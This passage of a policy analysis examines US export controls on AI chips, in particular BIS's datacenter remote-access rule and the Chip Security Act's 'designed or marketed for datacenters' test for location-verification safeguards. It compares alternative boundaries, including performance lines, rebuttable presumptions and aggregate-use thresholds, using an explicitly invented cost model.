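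Morrison Foerster's description of the control's scope suggests that gaming cards don't count toward the threshold, but the firm doesn't address this situation. The older instruction on license applications also suggests this, since applicants had to add up the chips they were asking to export. However, BIS wrote the rule to limit "a significant volume of computing power", and gaming cards also provide computing power. An operator near the threshold would be wise to ask BIS before leaving them out.

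### Objections from industry

As soon as BIS released the rule, Nvidia warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Cloud companies have reason to worry because they often know less about their customers than chip exporters know about theirs. A customer might be a Singaporean start-up with investors in several countries, or a reseller that rents the servers out again. The rule covers indirect access, so cloud companies have to look beyond the company that pays the bill.

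Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier datacenter deployments "significant but contestable". Operators who relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 could reasonably have believed that renting chips to Chinese companies was legal, and they will resist any suggestion that it wasn't. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, Wiley interprets the new rule as narrowing the old position without overturning it entirely. Remote access below the threshold remains free of this control.

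A Chinese company could still divide up a large order, for example by renting 757 H200s from each of ten unconnected datacenters for a total of 7,570. BIS anticipated part of this problem by adding together the TPP of linked datacenters. The provision should cover a company that spreads one training run across several sites, since the sites would have to work closely together. It is less likely to cover a company that runs separate copies of a finished model at each site, because the copies don't need to communicate.

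The exemption for recommender systems has a similar weakness, because the same GPUs can recommend videos for a social media app during the day and train a language model at night. An operator that relies on the exemption must either be able to see what its customer is running or rely on what the customer says. BIS accepted this difficulty because it doesn't consider recommender systems the same kind of security threat, and because a blanket rule would have affected ordinary online shops.

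The details may still change. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to focus on the size of the threshold and how linked datacenters are added together.

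## Whether vendor intent can mark where governance obligations begin

Congress may soon extend the datacenter test from licensing to safeguards against smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have such a safeguard, for example a way to verify their location, and the latest version limits this requirement to chips "designed or marketed" for datacenters. A boundary that works for licensing may not work for safeguards, because a license concerns one sale, while a safeguard has to stay with a chip for years and through several owners.

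### The bill before Congress

Location verification has become a key proposal for enforcing chip controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, lead the Chip Security Act in the House, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorses the bill.

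The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), identified the chips it covered by control-list number, including 3A090. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. His amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), still starts from 3A090 and related entries but excludes products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center."

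Unlike Note 2, this exclusion has no performance limit. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card and the Workstation Edition of its RTX PRO 6000 are too fast for Note 2, but neither would need a safeguard under the amendment as long as it fails the datacenter test. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Jim Banks and five colleagues proposed to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, has a similar exclusion, also without a performance limit.

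The amendment lets the Commerce Department choose among several safeguards:

- periodic audits or inventories where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic statements from a reliable company that it can account for all its chips
- location checks in which a chip exchanges messages with a trusted server
- other methods that give the department enough confidence

A location check can use the time a chip takes to reply to a server. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

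The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

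The bill now has a good chance of passing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on December 3. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) says his was the last approval the sponsors needed to add three of those bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the defense bill. The final wording may differ from the June amendment.

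### What the boundary has to do

Neither bill explains what makes a good boundary, but four criteria follow from the way such a safeguard would work.

Outsiders should be able to check which chips need location verification. If a card in a Malaysian datacenter doesn't respond to a location check, an inspector has to know whether it was required to. The amendment allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of each covered chip's location and user but doesn't require one. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be mandatory. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, also points out that the bill allows inspections on a predictable schedule, which would give an operator time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

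A vendor should also have to give up speed or customers to avoid the duty, rather than just rewrite a brochure.

The boundary should stay stable over the chip's life, because a vendor has to know which products to equip with location verification before it sells them. A vendor might be able to add it later in a software update, since the amendment doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require physical changes to a chip for this purpose. But the owner would have to install the update, and an owner who planned to smuggle the chip wouldn't.

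Finally, the boundary should track risk, covering chips whose diversion would matter and few others. Each additional product covered adds costs and may create a new security weakness, which the amendment directs the department to study. This criterion conflicts with stability because a chip's risk depends partly on how its owner uses it, which can change.

### The case for vendor intent

Consumer products have an even stronger claim to exemption from a location safeguard than from export licensing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* described the 2023 exclusion as a way to permit exports of chips for consumer applications. A license requirement for such a chip would burden its exporter, while location checks would affect the person who plays games on it at home and reveal roughly where that person lives.

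The safeguards in the amendment also suit datacenters much better than homes. An auditor can count 10,000 chips in one building but can't visit 10,000 homes to do the same. A cloud company can also state that it controls all its servers, which a shop can't do for the graphics cards it sold last year because it doesn't know where they are. The datacenter test therefore selects the products that are most practical to safeguard.

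A narrow boundary would also limit the harm to American sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) told BIS that some foreign customers avoid American components even when the export rules don't directly affect them, because they fear future restrictions they can't fully understand. Tracking gaming cards would give many more buyers a reason to avoid American components.

The marketing test takes little work to apply because exporters already use it. A new law that adopted it wouldn't need a laboratory or another technical measure, and most products are easy to classify.

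Vendors also can't easily sell datacenter chips in large numbers while hiding what they are for. Operators want to know which servers a card fits, how to cool it, and how long the vendor will support it in a datacenter. Publishing this information creates evidence that the vendor intends the chip for datacenters, but a vendor that withholds it loses customers to competitors. If the Commerce Department offered easier export terms for chips with safeguards, as the amendment asks it to consider, some vendors might even want the datacenter label.

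Nvidia has already accepted some tracking without a law requiring it. Faisal reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced it would require customers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia chose these customers by their business, so the boundary it drew depends more on how chips are used than on how they are labeled.

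### The case against

The vendor controls most of the evidence for the test, since it writes the product literature and holds the design documents and customer messages. Under BIS's foundry presumption, chip factories must look into this kind of question, but the amendment directs the Commerce Department to apply its requirements to factories only if they also design the chips. An inspector would have to start with the vendor's own account.

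The argument that a dishonest vendor loses customers assumes those customers can buy something better. A Chinese company that can't get enough datacenter chips may accept a workstation card without server support. A smuggler might prefer such a card because it wouldn't reveal its location. A vendor that hides a chip's purpose could therefore lose honest customers but attract the buyers Congress is trying to stop.

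A chip's usefulness can also change after launch while its label stays the same. Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090 in October 2022 with direct communication between cards disabled in software. Gupta and colleagues describe how the start-up Tiny Corp. released drivers in June 2024 that restored that communication. This made the card more useful in a datacenter without changing how Nvidia had designed or marketed it.

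The amendment requires the Commerce Department to revise the definition of covered products routinely, but only to limit it to datacenter products. The department could use this power to remove products covered by mistake, but not to add a gaming card that had become popular in datacenters.

Resale further weakens the link between the vendor's purpose and the chip's use. In comments on another part of the 2023 rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association described an exporter that ships chips to a server manufacturer, which sells servers to distributors, who resell them to their own customers. Even at the first sale, the exporter may not know who will end up using the chips. After a second or third sale, one can infer very little about the current owner from the vendor's original intent.

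### When avoiding the duty pays

The dispute over lost customers is partly about amounts of money. A vendor that cares only about profit will avoid the obligation if:

G > L + p × F

G is the profit the vendor gains by avoiding the obligation, including the saved cost of the safeguard and the profit from any extra sales to buyers who don't want one. L is the profit the vendor loses when datacenter customers go elsewhere, p is the chance of a penalty, and F is the size of that penalty.

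The figures below are invented. The large vendor sells 1,000,000 cards a year and the small one sells 10,000. Each could avoid the safeguard by removing every mention of datacenters from its marketing.

| | Large vendor | Small vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering cost saved | $10 million | $10 million |
| Other costs saved, at $50 a card | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| Profit from buyers who don't want the safeguard | $140 million | $9.5 million |
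| **Total gain (G)** | **$200 million** | **$20 million** |
| Profit lost on datacenter customers (L) | $800 million | $2 million |
| Chance of a penalty (p) | 30% | 10% |
| Penalty (F) | $1 billion | $50 million |
| **Total expected cost (L + p × F)** | **$1.1 billion** | **$7 million** |

The large vendor would lose $900 million by hiding its purpose. Hiding it wouldn't be worthwhile even if BIS never punished anyone, because the lost sales alone would cost the company four times what it would gain.

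The small vendor would gain a net $13 million. It has few established datacenter customers to lose, and BIS is less likely to notice it. To change the vendor's decision, BIS would have to raise the chance of a penalty above 36 percent or the penalty above $180 million. The engineering cost is also $1,000 a card for the small vendor, compared with $10 for the large one. A shared design that cut the total engineering cost to $1 million would reduce the small vendor's net gain, but the vendor would still gain $11 million against an expected cost of $7 million.

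These results depend on the invented numbers, and the formula leaves out some real deterrents. The amendment would treat a violation as a breach of the main US export control statute, so a manager who deliberately broke the law could go to prison. The formula also assumes that a vendor must choose one label for everything it sells.

The large vendor could do better by selling two editions. Suppose it puts the safeguard on 200,000 server cards and sells the other 800,000 as workstation cards without it. It saves $40 million on the workstation cards and still earns $140 million from buyers who don't want the safeguard. It loses no datacenter customers, since they can buy the server edition. With a 5 percent chance of the same $1 billion penalty, its expected gain is $130 million. Lost sales would therefore deter a large vendor from relabelling its whole range but not from splitting it, and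 splitting is legal if the vendor really doesn't design or market the workstation edition for datacenters.

### Four cases

No court or agency has decided how a safeguard law would apply to the following cases. The answers are inferences from the wording of the test and the two bills.

Suppose a company designs an AI chip, uses it only in its own datacenters, and never advertises it. The chip meets the test on design alone, so the company would need a safeguard when it sent the chip to a datacenter abroad. This is the right result if someone could steal the chip or the company could later sell it.

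Outsiders would have trouble checking it, though, because there is no product literature and no customer to ask. One of the permitted safeguards is a periodic statement from an American company that keeps continuous control of its chips. If the Commerce Department accepted such a statement, both the chip's classification and the safeguard would depend largely on the company's own statements.

The U.S. Senate bill would require companies to offer chips to American buyers first, but it exempts products made exclusively for internal use. That exemption makes sense in a rule about customers, since these products have none, but it would make less sense in a rule about smuggling.

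A vendor might sell a fast workstation card for engineers and never mention servers in its literature. A cloud company then orders 20,000 of them. As with the reported Chinese orders for the RTX PRO 5500, the card's status would depend on whether the vendor did more than fill the order. The card's speed makes no difference under the amendment, even though the cloud company could use all 20,000 cards for AI.

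The amendment also uses two versions of the phrase. The definition excludes products that aren't for "a data center", but under another provision, nothing directs the Commerce Department to require safeguards on products that aren't for "artificial intelligence datacenter use." A card that its vendor markets to datacenters for rendering films would meet the definition, but the department might not have to require a safeguard on it. Since the same card can probably also run AI models, the narrower wording gives vendors another way to avoid safeguards.

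A dealer could buy used RTX 3090 and RTX 4090 gaming cards from thousands of people and sell them to a datacenter operator. Gupta and colleagues cite reports that Chinese users were running AI on both models. Nvidia marketed the cards to gamers, and the gamers used them as Nvidia intended, so the marketing test would misclassify the cards even though nobody lied.

A duty on the operator would work better. BIS's November 2026 control on datacenters that serve Chinese companies imposes such a duty, but its coverage still depends partly on whether the chips are marketed for datacenters. An operator would pass its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP with 2,271 RTX 4090s, which are in 3A090. The operator could reach the same total with 5,282 RTX 3090s, but those probably wouldn't count, because Note 2 excludes them.

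Companies classify chips under 3A090 when they need to export them, so a vendor that makes and sells its chips only in the United States may never have checked whether they meet the datacenter test. Such a vendor would need an American factory, because sending its design files to a foundry in Taiwan would itself be an export.

The amendment exempts chips inside the United States, so this vendor would have no duty. If a customer later shipped its servers to a datacenter in Brazil, the customer would have to classify the chips and find out what the vendor had intended. A smuggler would skip these steps and get chips that had never had a safeguard. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom Faisal quotes, wants to tag "any chip that leaves the United States", but that is hard to do for a chip whose maker never expected it to leave.

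A law that covered every datacenter chip, including those sold within the US, would close this gap. The vendor would then have to apply the test for the first time, without the experience and legal advice that exporters have. It could decide obvious cases from its own marketing, but BIS would have no earlier filings to check its answer against.

### Other ways to draw the boundary

A pure performance line would ignore the vendor's purpose. The U.S. Senate bill contains one that Congress could use if it removed the datacenter exclusion. Its TPP and density thresholds cover the same range as 3A090's two tiers, and the bill adds any chip that reaches one of these speeds:

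- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second
- link bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second
- a combined total of 1,700 gigabytes per second

The bandwidth figures would cover Nvidia's H20, which falls outside 3A090. The first bandwidth figure also matches the limit that reportedly led Nvidia to replace the RTX 5090 D. But without the datacenter exclusion, the TPP figures would cover the RTX 4080, and many gamers would then have to accept the safeguard. A higher threshold would exempt them but could miss important chips. For example, a safeguard that applied only above the BIS (2026) ceilings for case-by-case license review would miss the H200.

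Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. The bill would make BIS wait 36 months before adding new technical measures. At the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, Nvidia's datacenter GPUs would become more than four times as fast in that time. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) makes a similar criticism of the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on providers of AI models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. That number is fixed, while the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months.

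Chip companies themselves sometimes prefer performance criteria to marketing labels. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that it saw no logical reason to exclude a datacenter chip from NAC because of its performance density if its TPP is below 4800. It argued that Note 2 already treats desktop chips below that level as less of a concern, so datacenter chips below it should at least qualify for notification.

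A rebuttable presumption would require a safeguard on every chip above a performance threshold unless the vendor showed that the chip isn't for datacenters. If the evidence was unclear, the safeguard would still be required. The vendor could use documents from the chip's development as evidence, and the Commerce Department could withdraw an exemption for future sales if datacenters began buying the chip in large numbers. The small vendor in the invented example couldn't avoid the requirement by staying silent, because it would have to request an exemption. But the department would have more cases to decide, and small companies might wait months for an answer, as some chip designers now do under the foundry presumption.

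An aggregate-use threshold would apply to a datacenter once it had enough computing power, regardless of how its chips were labeled. Ansari describes several ways to check this from outside. Cloud companies already record which chips their customers use and for how long. Software has identified AI training across ten kinds of model with 95 percent accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and a customer can divide its work among several cloud companies.

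A more basic problem with using the threshold to trigger a safeguard on the chip is that a vendor can't know at the time of sale whether a card will end up in a large datacenter. So the duty would have to fall on the operator, which could accept audits or keep an inventory.

The table compares the four approaches. The entries are judgments based on the evidence above, and no published proposal rates them in this way.

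| Trigger | Can outsiders check it? | Is it costly to game? | Is it stable over the chip's life? | Does it track risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datacenter test | Partly. Advertising is public, but plans and private sales talks aren't. | Yes for a vendor that would lose datacenter customers. No for one with few to lose or with two editions. | The label is stable, but the chip's use isn't. | Well for training the largest models, poorly for smaller work |
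| Performance line | Yes, by measurement | Fairly. The vendor must give up speed, but perhaps only a little. | Yes for the chip, but the line gets out of date. | Fairly, if it includes memory and links. It also covers gaming cards. |
| Rebuttable presumption | Yes for the line, partly for the exemption | Fairly. The vendor must persuade the agency. | Mostly. The agency can change an exemption for later sales. | Better than a line alone if the agency reviews exemptions well |
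| Aggregate-use threshold | Yes, with access to the operator's records | Fairly. Customers can divide their work. | No. It changes with the operator's equipment and customers. | Best, because it follows actual use |

Vendor intent therefore works better as a ground for exemption than as the boundary. For a safeguard that has to be on the chip at the time of sale, the rule could presume, based on a chip's performance, that the safeguard is required. Vendors could use the same evidence of purpose to seek an exemption, but they would have to prove their case. A separate duty on large datacenters could cover the second-hand gaming cards that no rule for vendors would reach.

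Congress could make a smaller improvement by adding Note 2's limit of 4800 to the amendment's exclusion. The RTX 4080 would still not need the safeguard, but the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition would. Some gamers and engineers would have to accept tracking, but a vendor could no longer exempt its fastest chips by selling them for desktops.
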